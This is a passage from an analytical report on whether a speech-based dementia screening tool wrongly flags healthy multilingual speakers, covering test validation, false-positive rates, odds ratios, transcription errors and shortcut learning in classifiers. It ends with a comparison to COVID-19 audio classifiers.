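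RUDAS alone missed 14 of the 66 patients, and the full MCE caught ten of those 14. The low false alarm rate for RUDAS in Yorkshire is therefore probably due partly to the test being lenient. The MCE's extra ten-picture memory task presumably helps detect dementia while it is still mild.

The MCE did less well in Sweden. Torkpoor and colleagues tested 117 patients at four memory clinics, 56 of whom had dementia. At the same cut-off of 70, sensitivity was 84% and specificity 74%. Dementia was harder to distinguish in this group because everyone had come to the clinic with suspected impairment. Of the 61 people without dementia, 36 had mild cognitive impairment, so some of the false positives were people with a real but milder impairment. Raising the cut-off to 72 would have increased sensitivity to 89% but reduced specificity to 65%.

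The Swedish study was also a fairly strict test of the MCE, because clinicians used the MMSE but not the MCE when making their diagnoses. That should have favoured the MMSE, yet the MCE separated patients with and without dementia at least as well, and about equally well in foreign-born and Swedish-born patients. However, only 15 of the foreign-born patients had dementia, too few to estimate sensitivity for them with any precision.

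The largest study, *Diagnostic accuracy of the Multicultural Cognitive Examination (MCE) for detection of MCI* (Kjaergaard, Delgado-Álvarez and colleagues, 2026), pools data from 11 countries. Of its 1,449 participants, 1,001 were cognitively intact, 140 had mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and 308 had dementia. More than half had immigrant backgrounds, from 63 countries of origin. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen healthy person scores better than a randomly chosen patient, was 0.95 for dementia and 0.84 for MCI. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC summarises accuracy across all possible cut-offs, so a clinic still needs the sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off it uses.

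The weaker result for MCI matters because CognoMemory is meant to detect MCI too. In Sweden, patients with MCI averaged 70.5 points, almost exactly the cut-off, so a team that labelled everyone scoring 70 or more as healthy would probably mislabel about half of them. A speech model trained on those labels would learn to classify early decline as healthy. The MCE can support a reference diagnosis of MCI, but a clinician should make it.

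These studies' sensitivity figures can't simply replace the one missing from the Yorkshire study, because they tested people differently. Most of the foreign-born patients in Sweden had an interpreter, whereas everyone in Yorkshire took the tests in English. *Screening tools for dementia assessment in UK based ethnic minorities* (Calia and Parra, 2024) tested people aged 60 and over with RUDAS in English, without interpreters. The South Asian participants averaged 25 points, against 28 for the majority group. Their average is uncomfortably close to the cut-off of 23, but the study had only 43 people and relied on their own reports that they were healthy, so a few undiagnosed cases could have lowered it.

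### Translating a test, adapting it or using an interpreter

Translating a test removes the language barrier but leaves others in place. Khan, Mirza and Waheed (2022), in *Developing guidelines for the translation and cultural adaptation of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment*, explain that a question can keep its meaning in translation but still refer to something unfamiliar. A question about a Western historical figure, for example, tests memory only in people who once knew the answer. The MoCA's website offers 62 versions in 54 languages, including six in Chinese and a separate English version for Singapore. Translated versions may also differ in difficulty. *A cross cultural study of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment* compared English, German, French and Greek speakers on a version called the MoCA-H and found that their average scores differed by up to 2.6 points, after allowing for age,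 sex and schooling.

Cultural adaptation replaces unsuitable questions with ones that measure the same ability at the same difficulty. Khan and colleagues combined 52 publications with questionnaires from 17 people who had adapted the MoCA, and set out how each question had changed and why. Their guidelines could help someone produce a MoCA for British South Asian patients. The adapted test that NHS memory services already use is the ACE-III. Researchers followed the same method to create an Urdu version, gave it to 25 healthy Urdu speakers and interviewed them about whether the questions suited their culture. This shows whether the questions make sense, but not whether the test detects dementia. *Experiences of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Tests in Memory Services* (Own, 2025) reports interviews with ten patients, relatives and staff about the adapted ACE-III.

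A memory service in Manchester has built a test for Somali speakers, the MSCAT. According to a trial record on Syfrah, no suitable dementia test existed for people from Somalia. The trial assesses whether older Somali people find the MSCAT acceptable and whether staff can easily give and score it. If it also proves accurate, a team in Sheffield could use it instead of developing a new test.

Arranging an interpreter is quicker than developing a new test. The Dutch researchers had written Turkish and Arabic versions of RUDAS but translated it on the spot for 54 patients who spoke other languages. Those patients may have heard slightly different questions. Calia and Parra also warn that an interpreter may answer for the patient. RUDAS probably works better through an interpreter than most tests do, because much of it involves pointing, moving and drawing. Doctors already use it this way, and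 a clinician quoted in the Race Equality Foundation's *The assessment and diagnosis of dementia* prefers it when working through an interpreter.

*A National Memory Clinic Survey to Assess Provision for People from Diverse Backgrounds in England and Wales* found that 14 services (70% of those that replied) used an alternative to the standard tests, most often RUDAS or a translated ACE. They also asked relatives about changes and looked at how well the patient managed daily life. A developer who collects diagnoses from several clinics should therefore record which test each patient took, in which language and with whose help, because "healthy" may otherwise mean something different for Punjabi speakers in Leeds and in London.

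Moving the test to a computer does not make it fair. *Comparison of Computerised and Pencil-and-Paper Neuropsychological Assessments* (Page, Croot and colleagues, 2021) reports on 1,037 Australians aged 70 to 90, without a dementia diagnosis, who were tested in English. The 164 from other language backgrounds did worse than the others on both the computerised and the paper tests, though the gap was smaller on the computer.

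### The dispute over separate norms

The easiest way to adapt a test is to keep its questions and change the score that counts as normal. Clinicians compare a patient's score with norms, which are the typical scores of healthy people of similar age and schooling, and sometimes of the same language or ethnic group.

Supporters of separate norms point out that a common cut-off already reflects the norms of one group, usually White people taking the test in their first language. *Mild cognitive impairment and neuropsychological examination* reports that the main diagnostic systems require clinicians diagnosing MCI to use norms that suit the patient's age, education, country and culture. It adds that Norwegian and Scandinavian norms differ enough from the original, often American, ones to change some diagnoses. The same reasoning seems to support separate norms for Somali speakers in Sheffield.

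Lowering a test's cut-off reduces false positives but also misses more people with real disease. HealthDay's *Lower cutoff points for Montreal Cognitive Assessment needed* reports on a study of 231 people who took the MoCA in English or Spanish. Counting scores of 23 or below as impaired gave a false positive rate of 79%. The researchers proposed a cut-off of 18.5 for the English version, which reduced the rate to 23% but detected only 65% of people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. They proposed 16.5 for the Spanish version, with similar results. These may still be the best cut-offs available for the MoCA in this group.

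People with little education lose points because they are unused to tests, but they also have a higher risk of dementia. Goudsmit and colleagues cite an estimate that the risk is 1.59 times as high without secondary education. If researchers build norms for this group from volunteers, some of whom have undetected dementia, the norms will be too low, and adjusting for schooling will hide some cases of dementia.

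The right adjustment depends on how much of a group's lower score comes from the test and how much from disease. Among the Yorkshire volunteers, whose mean age was 50, nearly all of the gap must come from the test. Among people of 80, nobody can tell the two apart without an independent diagnosis. *Culturally and linguistically diverse patients in an Italian memory clinic* reports that RUDAS and the MMSE agreed in 21 of 26 patients. In the other five, RUDAS indicated normal cognition and the MMSE indicated impairment, and either test could have been wrong.

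Suppose the woman from Somalia would have scored 24 on the MoCA while healthy, and early dementia has brought her down to 20. The standard cut-off of 26 would have flagged her before she was ill, and a cut-off of 18.5 would miss her dementia now. Only a comparison with her own earlier score would show the decline, so teams have good reason to retest their healthy volunteers after a year or two.

If norms are necessary, they should adjust for the factors that lower scores rather than for ethnicity as such. Neither the 2019 validation nor the 2026 pooled study found that minority or immigrant status affected MCE scores, but age and schooling did affect them. In 2019, adjusting for age and schooling raised the AUC only from 0.984 to 0.991, so the Danish centre recommends the unadjusted score. Kjaergaard and colleagues have since used far more data to produce norms that adjust for both.

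Dataset builders can start before the dispute is settled. They can give everyone the same test, including monolingual English speakers, and store the answer to each item along with age, schooling and the age at which the person learned English. Researchers can later apply different norms and see whether a model's error rates change. If the team gave the MoCA to monolingual English speakers and the MCE to everyone else, nobody could separate the effect of the test from the effect of the language.

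A biological marker could provide a check independent of language. In *Combining plasma p-tau217 and cross-cultural cognitive tests*, Kjaergaard, Simonsen and colleagues (2025) measured p-tau217, a blood protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, in 201 memory clinic patients from 42 countries who had also taken the MCE. Such a marker can help show whether a low score reflects Alzheimer's disease, but it does not measure how well someone thinks or rule out other dementias.

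### What multilingual speech datasets can and cannot test

Researchers can use the multilingual speech collections that Pahar and colleagues list, ADReSS-M, TAUKADIAL and MultiConAD, to test whether signs of decline found in one language also appear in another. A team building a Mandarin version of CognoMemory could use the Chinese recordings to develop speech recognition and choose features before it recruits anyone in Sheffield.

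Good results in several languages are a poor guide to how a model will judge people speaking English as a second language. Suppose a model is trained on Mandarin speakers in China and English speakers in the United States, and performs well on both. In each country, the healthy speakers are using their first language and pause little, while the impaired speakers pause more, so the model learns to associate long pauses with impairment. A healthy woman who learned English at 40 pauses to look for an English word, but neither group includes healthy people who pause for that reason. The good results therefore don't show whether the model would wrongly flag her as impaired.

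Diagnoses may also differ between countries. If clinicians in one country use a lower MoCA cut-off than those in another, two people with the same score and the same speech can have different labels. A drop in accuracy between languages might then come from the labels, and similar accuracy might hide a difference in how ill the patients are.

A direct test needs English recordings of second-language speakers, with and without impairment, in the country where clinics will use the tool, and their diagnoses must be made in their strongest language. Pahar and colleagues attribute the lack of such studies to a lack of data. Of the second-language speakers needed, their own recordings include only those without impairment.

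## Measuring false alarms in each language group

Pahar and colleagues measured how often CognoMemory wrongly labels healthy multilingual speakers as impaired, using more than 263 hours of speech from 1,395 participants. The gap between multilingual and monolingual speakers is too large to be chance, but how much of it comes from language is unclear because the groups also differed in other ways.

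### How the team tested the tool

The training set contained 974 people who spoke only English: 56 with dementia, 150 with MCI and 768 healthy. The other 421 people, all healthy, formed six test groups. Two groups spoke only English, one older (56 people) and one younger (163). The other four came from the community centres in Sheffield and Bradford.

The 974 people included no multilingual speakers, so the team used five-fold cross-validation to include some in the training data. They split each test group into fifths, trained the classifier on the 974 people plus four fifths of every test group, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They did this five times, holding back a different fifth each time, so that everyone in the test groups was classified once by a version of the classifier that had not been trained on their data.

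In each round, the training data therefore included about 160 multilingual speakers, all labelled healthy. If anything, this should have reduced false alarms in this group. False alarm rates might be higher for a group missing from the training data, such as Polish speakers.

The team compared a support vector machine (SVM) given sound features, an SVM given word-based features (TF-IDF), and large language models trained further on the transcripts. An SVM looks for the boundary that best separates labelled groups. Everyone in the test groups was healthy, so a classifier's accuracy is the share of people it labelled healthy, and every error is a false alarm. Average accuracy across the six groups was 67% with sound features, 71% with word features and 73% with the language models.

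### The results for each group

The results below come from the language models, the most accurate of the three. The team calculated the counts of people from the percentages, so each may be off by one. The last column shows the range of true rates that fit each count (the 95% confidence interval).

| Group | People | Labelled MCI | Labelled dementia | False positive rate | People wrongly flagged | Plausible range |
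|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, English only | 56 | 11% | 5% | 16% | 9 | 9–28% |
| Younger, English only | 163 | 8% | 4% | 12% | 20 | 8–18% |
| Somali | 54 | 25% | 12% | 37% | 20 | 25–50% |
| Chinese | 47 | 18% | 10% | 28% | 13 | 17–42% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 51 | 24% | 7% | 31% | 16 | 20–45% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 50 | 10% | 25% | 35% | 18 | 24–50% |

All four multilingual groups had higher rates than both monolingual groups, though the study is too small to rank the four.

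A quarter of the South Asian group from Sheffield were wrongly labelled as having dementia, a more frightening error than a label of MCI. This was the only group in which dementia labels were more common than MCI labels. In the other three, MCI labels were clearly more common, yet Pahar and colleagues write that multilingual speakers in general were more likely to be mislabelled as having dementia. They link the Sheffield result to the South Yorkshire accent, which is doubtful because the language models worked from transcripts, and an accent affects a transcript only when the transcription software gets a word wrong.

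### Relative risk and odds ratio

Pooling the groups gives a more precise estimate of the gap. The tool flagged 29 of the 219 monolingual speakers (9 + 20), or 13.2%, and 67 of the 202 multilingual speakers (20 + 13 + 16 + 18), or 33.2%. The difference is 20 percentage points, or about one extra false alarm for every five healthy multilingual people tested.

Dividing 33.2 by 13.2 gives a relative risk of about 2.5, meaning that a healthy multilingual speaker was about two and a half times as likely as a healthy monolingual speaker to receive a false alarm. The counts are compatible with a true figure between about 1.7 and 3.7. The relative risk is about 2.1 when the comparison is limited to the older monolingual group, which is closer in age to memory clinic patients.

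Pahar and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 3.25 (95% confidence interval 2.01 to 5.26). The odds of a false alarm are the number of people who had one divided by the number who did not, rather than by everyone in the group. The odds were 67/135, or about 0.50, for multilingual speakers and 29/190, or about 0.15, for monolingual speakers. Dividing the unrounded odds gives 3.25.

An odds ratio is close to the relative risk when the outcome is rare, below about 10%, but the two differ more as the outcome becomes common, and people often mistake one for the other. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives the example of a drug trial in which 85% of treated patients survive, compared with 70% on placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but patients on the drug are only 1.2 times as likely to survive. In the Sheffield study, someone who read the odds ratio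 of 3.25 as a relative risk would expect 43% of healthy multilingual speakers to get a false alarm, but the actual figure was 33%.

The odds ratio has an advantage over the relative risk because it measures the same gap whether one counts false alarms or correct results. By relative risk, multilingual speakers were 2.5 times as likely to be flagged but 0.77 times as likely to be cleared, which sounds much milder. It is therefore best to publish the two false-alarm rates, 13% and 33%, next to any ratio.

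### Which parts of the test produce the gap

The team also compared the groups on each of the 14 prompts. With sound features, no prompt showed a statistically significant gap. With both word features and the language models, the same five prompts showed significant gaps. These were the questions about recent news and school, the two fluency tasks and the reading passage. The language models also showed gaps on two other prompts, one of them a picture description. Chance alone would produce about two significant results across 42 comparisons, so those two deserve little weight. Chance is unlikely to explain the five gaps found with both methods, although both used transcripts and so were not fully independent.

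This makes sound features look fairer, but they were also the least accurate. On average across the six groups, the sound-based classifier wrongly flagged about a third of healthy people. Its results for monolingual and multilingual speakers were more alike largely because it did worse on monolingual speakers than the language models did.

The memory questions could plausibly explain some of the word-based errors. The team listed the most distinctive words in different groups' answers. People with dementia often named places. Healthy monolingual speakers also named public figures, such as British prime ministers, while South Asian speakers tended to mention Pakistan or Lahore. A healthy woman who went to school in Lahore and follows Pakistani news might therefore give answers similar to those of the dementia group. The lists don't show that the classifier relied on these words, but the team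 could test this by replacing every place name in the transcripts with the word "place" and checking whether the false alarms fall.

False alarms in the fluency tasks may come from what people can say as well as how a classifier judges it. Illingworth, Khan and colleagues found in *Developing a more equitable language‐based automated assessment of cognition* (2025) that healthy Somali participants scored significantly lower than monolingual English speakers on both tasks, which were naming animals and naming words beginning with P, a sound Somali lacks. The transcription software also made significantly more errors on these tasks than on the others.

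Everyone reads the same words in the reading passage, so a word-based classifier can tell readers apart only by the words they misread or skipped, or that the software transcribed wrongly. A gap in false alarm rates between language groups on this task suggests that reading fluency or transcription errors affect the result.

The team found a similar gap when it trained a model to predict MMSE scores. With word features, the typical error (the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses) was 1.50 points for monolingual speakers and 2.39 for multilingual speakers, or 59% higher. The error was largest for the South Asian group from Sheffield, at 3.24. Using word features instead of sound features reduced the error from 1.78 to 1.50 for monolingual speakers, but made almost no difference for multilingual speakers (2.40 and 2.39). Some of the extra error may come from the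 MMSE scores, which partly reflect people's English.

### Training on older American recordings

Many speech researchers train models on DementiaBank because few other public collections exist. Its best-known part, the Pitt corpus, has 104 healthy participants, 208 with dementia and 85 with no known diagnosis, according to TalkBank, the online archive that hosts it. *Limited connectedness of spontaneous speech may be a marker of dementia* reports that they joined a study at the University of Pittsburgh between March 1983 and March 1988. Participants had to be over 44 and have at least seven years of schooling, among other entry rules listed in *Beyond Individual Features*. Both the healthy participants and those with dementia described the "Cookie Theft" picture, a kitchen scene that CognoMemory also uses.

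The Sheffield team trained classifiers on these recordings and tested them on its own participants' descriptions of the same picture. The classifiers correctly identified 70% of healthy monolingual speakers and 58% of healthy multilingual speakers as healthy. This time the gap was significant for all three approaches, including the one based on sound.

The team describes this as a stronger bias than the one in its own data. It is more widespread, because on the same picture the CognoMemory-trained classifiers showed a significant gap only with the language models. But the difference of 12 percentage points is smaller than the 20 points in the main result, and the relative risk is 42 ÷ 30, or 1.4. The comparison is also uneven, since one result uses a single prompt and the other uses the whole test. Perhaps the more useful finding is that these classifiers, trained on Pittsburgh recordings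 from the 1980s, do poorly in Yorkshire even for monolingual British speakers, wrongly flagging 30% of them.

Background noise may be part of the reason. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, trained a model on only the silent gaps in the Pitt recordings. It distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with 98.9% accuracy. Another model, trained on the participants' voices, still classified participants correctly 83% of the time when tested on the interviewers' voices. After the researchers removed steady noise and evened out the volume, accuracy on silence fell to 63%, so the original recordings of the two groups evidently differed in their background sound.

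A sound-based classifier trained on the original files could therefore be responding to noise in the room. TalkBank now supplies versions with the noise removed, which should reduce this risk. The problem extends beyond dementia. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, tested five other collections, covering depression, Parkinson's disease, stuttering and slurred speech. Classifiers using only the silences often did as well as those using the full recordings.

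### A second analysis with the same centres

Illingworth and colleagues gave paper tests to 200 volunteers from the four centres, and the tests wrongly flagged anywhere from 2% to nearly half of them. They also ran CognoMemory on the volunteers and compared them with 219 healthy monolingual speakers. Their classifiers labelled each person either healthy or impaired, using transcripts from Whisper, a widely used speech recognition program. The table shows the share of healthy people whom each classifier correctly labelled healthy.

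| Group | Sound features | Word features | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 86% | 86% | 88% |
| Somali | 84% | 45% | 51% |
| Chinese | 90% | 58% | 56% |
| South Asian, Bradford | 64% | 56% | 51% |
| South Asian, Sheffield | 95% | 51% | 50% |

Illingworth and colleagues stress that the sound-based classifier cleared 83% of the ethnic minority volunteers, close to the 86% for monolingual speakers. They conclude that it recognised healthy people at a high rate whatever their language background. But the 83% is an average of four groups that range from 64% to 95%, and an average can hide the failures that a group-by-group test is meant to find. In Bradford, the classifier wrongly flagged 36% of healthy people, 2.6 times the monolingual rate and a gap about as large as the one in the main study.

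These results also weaken the idea that a South Yorkshire accent causes false alarms. If it did, a classifier that works from sound should have wrongly flagged many people in the South Asian group from Sheffield, but it wrongly flagged only 5% of them, the best result in the table.

The word-based classifiers did much worse than in the main study. The language model flagged about 48% of the multilingual volunteers, compared with 33% for the language models in the main study. One possible reason is that Pahar and colleagues added multilingual volunteers to their training data, whereas Illingworth and colleagues describe testing already trained models on the volunteers and do not mention training on any of them. If that is the main difference, including about 160 healthy multilingual speakers cut false alarms from about a half to a third. The number of labels and the transcription software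 may also have contributed. The change that reduced false alarms might also have made the classifiers miss more impaired multilingual speakers, whom neither study could test.

In both analyses, therefore, word-based classifiers made more false alarms among multilingual speakers. But the accuracy of sound features differed, averaging 67% in one analysis and 84% in the other with similar features and the same kind of classifier. Neither figure is enough reason for a developer to switch to sound features.

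### Whether transcription is equally good for everyone

If the software transcribed multilingual speakers less accurately, that alone could produce false alarms, because a garbled transcript looks like confused speech. The Sheffield team tested three transcription programs against manual transcripts for 349 participants. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the person said. The differences between groups were not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.13), and the team concluded that the programs performed comparably across groups.

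The test does not support that conclusion. A p-value of 0.13 means that differences at least this large would arise about 13% of the time if the groups were truly equal. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains that this kind of test can provide evidence against the assumption of no difference, but not for it. With few people or very variable data, the test can miss real differences.

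Whisper's word error rate was 0.60 for Somali speakers, or about 60 errors per hundred words, and 0.39 for healthy monolingual speakers. It was between 0.37 and 0.41 for the Chinese and South Asian groups, so pooling all multilingual speakers hides the higher rate for Somali speakers. NVIDIA's NeMo, another speech recognition program, had rates of 0.43 for Somali speakers and 0.39 for healthy monolingual speakers. A team that recruits Somali speakers would do well to choose NeMo, or at least to test both. Illingworth and colleagues used Whisper, which may help explain why their word-based classifier identified only 45% of Somali speakers as healthy.

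To show that transcription is equally good, a team needs an equivalence test. The team decides in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say five errors per hundred words, and then checks whether the confidence interval for the difference lies wholly within that limit. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* notes that the method uses familiar tools such as t-tests, so it needs little extra expertise. The Sheffield team could also run its classifiers on the manual transcripts it already has. If the gap in false alarms remained, transcription errors would not explain it.

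### Other differences between the groups

Apart from language, the groups differed in age, schooling and the place where people took the test. Any of these might affect speech.

Age is unlikely to explain the differences in false alarms between the groups. The tool flagged slightly more of the older monolingual speakers than the younger ones (16% and 12%), though the difference could easily be due to chance. If false alarms do rise with age, the multilingual groups should have had fewer of them, because they were younger. But the Somali group was the youngest, with a mean age of 41, and had the highest rate.

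Schooling is harder to rule out as an explanation. Illingworth and colleagues recorded it for their volunteers, who came from the same centres. The Chinese group averaged 16 years of education and had the lowest false positive rate in the main study. The South Asian group from Sheffield had the least, at 12.2 years, and the second-highest rate. Four groups are far too few to establish a pattern, but it would be easy to check in individual records whether people with less schooling had more false positives.

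English fluency doesn't explain the order of the groups. More than half of Illingworth and colleagues' Chinese volunteers had one of the two lowest ratings for spoken English, but the Chinese group had the fewest false alarms. In the Sheffield South Asian group, 33 of 51 people were fluent or had English as a first language, and on average they had started learning it before the age of five, yet about a third of the group received false alarms. Perhaps what people talk about, or the mixture of English they speak, matters more than how well they speak it. This remains uncertain because the differences between the four groups could be due to chance.

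The helpers' voices on some of the recordings may also affect the results. If a champion says "Any more animals?", the software may transcribe the question as part of the participant's answer, and a word-based classifier will then score the champion's words as the participant's.

Differences in the speech task can look like an effect of language. In an American study, *The Voice of Equity*, Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026) tested two classifiers on recordings from 2,058 people who spoke English, Spanish or Mandarin. One classifier correctly identified the diagnoses of 57% of English speakers and 45% of Spanish speakers, averaged across healthy people, people with MCI and people with Alzheimer's disease. But more than 90% of the Spanish recordings were of people reading sentences aloud, while the English ones included a wider range of tasks, such as describing pictures. Haghbin and colleagues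 suspect that the task explains the gap better than the language does. The Sheffield team avoided this problem by giving everyone the same 14 prompts.

The team could control for several of these differences at once by recording monolingual English speakers of similar age and schooling to the multilingual volunteers. The recordings would take place at a church hall or social club, with a trained local helper beside each speaker. If this group's false positive rate was also about 30%, the setting or schooling would be the cause, but if it was about 13%, language and culture would be more likely causes.

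### Whether the healthy participants were healthy

The study could count an alarm as false only by assuming that the person was well. In a later study, Pahar and colleagues warn that some volunteers who report their own diagnosis may not know they are impaired. They replaced doubtful labels with new ones based on tests of attention, memory and reasoning. On 150 people with clinically confirmed diagnoses, the classifier's F1 score for separating healthy from impaired people then rose from 0.70 to 0.83. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The labels of monolingual volunteers must therefore have contained a fair number of errors.

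Unrecognised illness still can't explain the gap. The multilingual rate would fall to the monolingual 13% only if about 46 of the 67 people flagged were impaired. That is nearly a quarter of the 202 volunteers, whose four groups had mean ages of 41 to 56. The two multicultural paper tests flagged fewer than 4% of the volunteers from these centres. If some of the 29 flagged monolingual speakers had undetected impairment, which is more likely among the older ones, the true gap would be wider than the study reports.

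Even so, a team should check. The way that takes the least work is to have a clinician who has not seen the tool's results assess everyone it flags and a random sample of those it clears. For the multilingual speakers in this study, that would have meant assessing the 67 people flagged and perhaps 30 of those cleared.

### What the rates would mean for 1,000 patients

A false positive rate is the share of healthy people the tool wrongly flags, but a doctor who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the patient is impaired. That also depends on how common impairment is among the people tested. Suppose 1,000 people from each group take the test, and in each group 100 are impaired and the tool catches 80 of them. Both rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the tool's sensitivity in multilingual speakers.

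| | English only | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired people correctly flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Healthy people wrongly flagged | 119 | 299 |
| Everyone flagged | 199 | 379 |
| Share of those flagged who are impaired | 40% | 21% |

Two in five alarms would be correct among monolingual speakers, but only one in five among multilingual speakers. For every 1,000 people tested in each group, the clinic would have to investigate 180 more healthy people in the multilingual group, some of them with interpreters. Doctors who noticed that most alarms for Somali patients were false might start to ignore the correct ones too.

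The contrast is smaller when more of the patients are ill. If 400 of the 1,000 people were impaired, as might happen in a memory clinic, 80% of flagged monolingual speakers and 62% of flagged multilingual speakers would be impaired. The tool would therefore do the most harm if it were used for mass screening of people with no symptoms.

The calculation may overstate the tool's performance for multilingual speakers, because it assumes equal sensitivity across language groups. If the tool caught only 60 of the 100 impaired multilingual people in the first example, the share of alarms that were correct would fall to 17%, and 40 impaired people instead of 20 would receive a falsely reassuring result.

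## Estimating missed cases when no impaired speakers were recorded

The 80 and 60 detected cases in those examples were guesses. Pahar and colleagues recorded no multilingual speakers with MCI or dementia, so nobody has measured how many such people CognoMemory would miss. If 100 Somali speakers with cognitive impairment took the test, it might miss anywhere from none to all of them.

Gaps like this are common in medical AI. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only 34 of the devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were linked to registered prospective trials. Most studies had small, homogeneous patient groups and limited subgroup analysis, and they often excluded vulnerable people.

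### Why the monolingual figure does not carry over

A tool with 80% sensitivity in monolingual patients may have a different sensitivity in other groups, and a simple model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the tool flags recordings that score above a cut-off, and that scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. If it flags 13.2% of healthy monolingual speakers and 80% of impaired ones, impairment must raise the average monolingual score by about 1.96 standard deviations.

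Healthy multilingual speakers had a false positive rate of 33.2%, which implies that their average score is about 0.68 standard deviations above that of healthy monolingual speakers. Sensitivity in the multilingual group depends on how far impairment raises their scores above that average.

| Effect of impairment on multilingual speakers' scores | Sensitivity for multilingual speakers |
|---|---|
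| As large as in monolingual speakers | 94% |
| Half as large | 71% |
| A quarter as large | 52% |
| None | 33% |

All four rows fit the Sheffield results equally well, because each has the same false positive rate of 33.2%.

Sensitivity could plausibly be high or low. Pauses caused by dementia may add to pauses caused by searching for an English word, which would push more impaired speakers over the cut-off. But a word-based classifier partly detects a shrinking vocabulary, and someone who learned English at 40 may already have had a small English vocabulary, so dementia would change her score less. She may also slip into Somali, which English transcription software could drop or turn into unrelated English words. With no impaired speakers in the data, a statistician who started from an informed guess about sensitivity would have nothing to update it with, so the final estimate would be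 the same guess.

### How healthy recruits can teach a model that accent means health

Adding healthy Somali speakers to the training data may reduce false alarms, but it can also lead the model to associate a Somali accent with being healthy, because every recording with that accent is labelled "healthy".

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, shows how this happens. It adds up weighted features to get the logarithm of a person's odds of being impaired:

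log-odds of impairment = a + b × pauses + c × accent

Here "pauses" is 1 for someone who makes long pauses and 0 otherwise, and "accent" is 1 for someone with a Somali accent and 0 otherwise. Training sets a, b and c to the values that make the diagnoses in the dataset most probable.

An invented training set has 1,000 monolingual speakers, 200 impaired and 800 healthy. Long pauses occur in 160 of the impaired speakers and 80 of the healthy ones, so the odds of impairment for someone with long pauses are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Among speakers without long pauses, 40 are impaired and 720 are healthy, so the odds are 1 to 18, a probability of 5%. In a logistic model, these odds give an intercept a of −2.89 and a coefficient b for long pauses of 3.58. If the model flags everyone with a probability above 50%, it correctly flags 160 of the 200 impaired people and wrongly flags 80 of the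 800 healthy ones.

Suppose the dataset also includes 100 healthy Somali speakers, 40 of whom pause for a long time while looking for English words. If c is 0, the model wrongly flags all 40. Training can change c, but only the Somali speakers determine its value, because c has no effect on monolingual speakers, whose accent value is 0. Every reduction in c raises the probability the model assigns to the Somali speakers' healthy diagnoses, and the dataset has no impaired Somali speaker whose diagnosis would become less probable.

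The table shows results for decreasing values of c, with a and b held at their monolingual values. The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the diagnoses of the 100 Somali speakers, and 0 would be a perfect fit. The last column is for a hypothetical later group of 100 impaired Somali speakers, 90 of whom make long pauses when they take the test.

| c | Probability of impairment, Somali speaker with long pauses | Log-likelihood | Healthy Somali speakers flagged | Impaired Somali speakers caught |
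|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | −47.2 | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| −2 | 21% | −10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 1.3% | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 0.01% | −0.004 | 0 | 0 |

The fit keeps improving as c falls, so the best value is minus infinity. Statisticians call this separation. Software either stops once the improvements become tiny or adds a penalty for large coefficients. A common penalty, half the square of c, would stop c at about −3.2. That hardly helps, because the model classifies every Somali speaker as healthy whenever c is below −0.69.

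Everything the developers can measure gets better. Errors in the training data fall from 160 to 120 out of 1,100 people, and the false positive rate among Somali speakers falls from 40% to zero. Sensitivity among Somali speakers also falls, from 90% to zero, but the developers cannot detect this because the dataset contains no impaired Somali speakers. Holding back some Somali speakers for testing would not help, since they are healthy too. A drop in false positives after adding healthy recruits is therefore not enough to show that a model has become fairer.

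CognoMemory has no "accent" variable, but a classifier could infer a speaker's background from the sound of the voice or from words such as "Lahore". Even with healthy multilingual speakers in the training data, the Sheffield classifiers flagged 28% to 37% of each multilingual group, so they did not treat a multilingual background as proof of health. CognoMemory could still use background as a sign of health, but nobody has observed this.

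One possible reason is that Pahar and colleagues weighted the classifier's errors to correct for the imbalance between diagnoses. Under the usual formula, a mistake on one of the 56 people with dementia would count about 14 times as much as a mistake on a healthy person, which would reduce the healthy recruits' influence on training. A milder version of the shortcut could still have lowered both false alarms and sensitivity, and the existing recordings can't rule that out.

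### COVID-19 recordings: a false signal from recruitment

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported that software could detect infection from a phone recording of a cough or voice. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 such papers by July 2022, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

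The UK government commissioned a much larger dataset to check these results. *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the dataset's two main recruitment routes in England between March 2021 and March 2022. One was a survey of randomly chosen people, few of whom were infected. To get more positive cases, the team also recruited through NHS Test and Trace, which mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been in contact with a case.

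As a result, infection and symptoms occurred together far more often in the dataset than in the population. Coppock and colleagues estimated the correlation at 0.66 under symptom-based recruitment, compared with 0.15 in a general population where 2% of people are infected. A classifier could do well by recognising people who sounded ill, whatever the cause.

Using recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of them infected, the best classifier reached an AUC of 0.846 on a random test set. Its AUC fell to 0.619 on a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, balanced by age, gender, recruitment route and symptoms such as cough and sore throat. That is not far above the 0.5 of random guessing, and some of that small advantage may come from differences between the groups that the team did not record. In a test set designed to resemble the general population, the audio classifier (0.733)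 did slightly worse than one that used only people's answers about symptoms, age and similar details (0.757).

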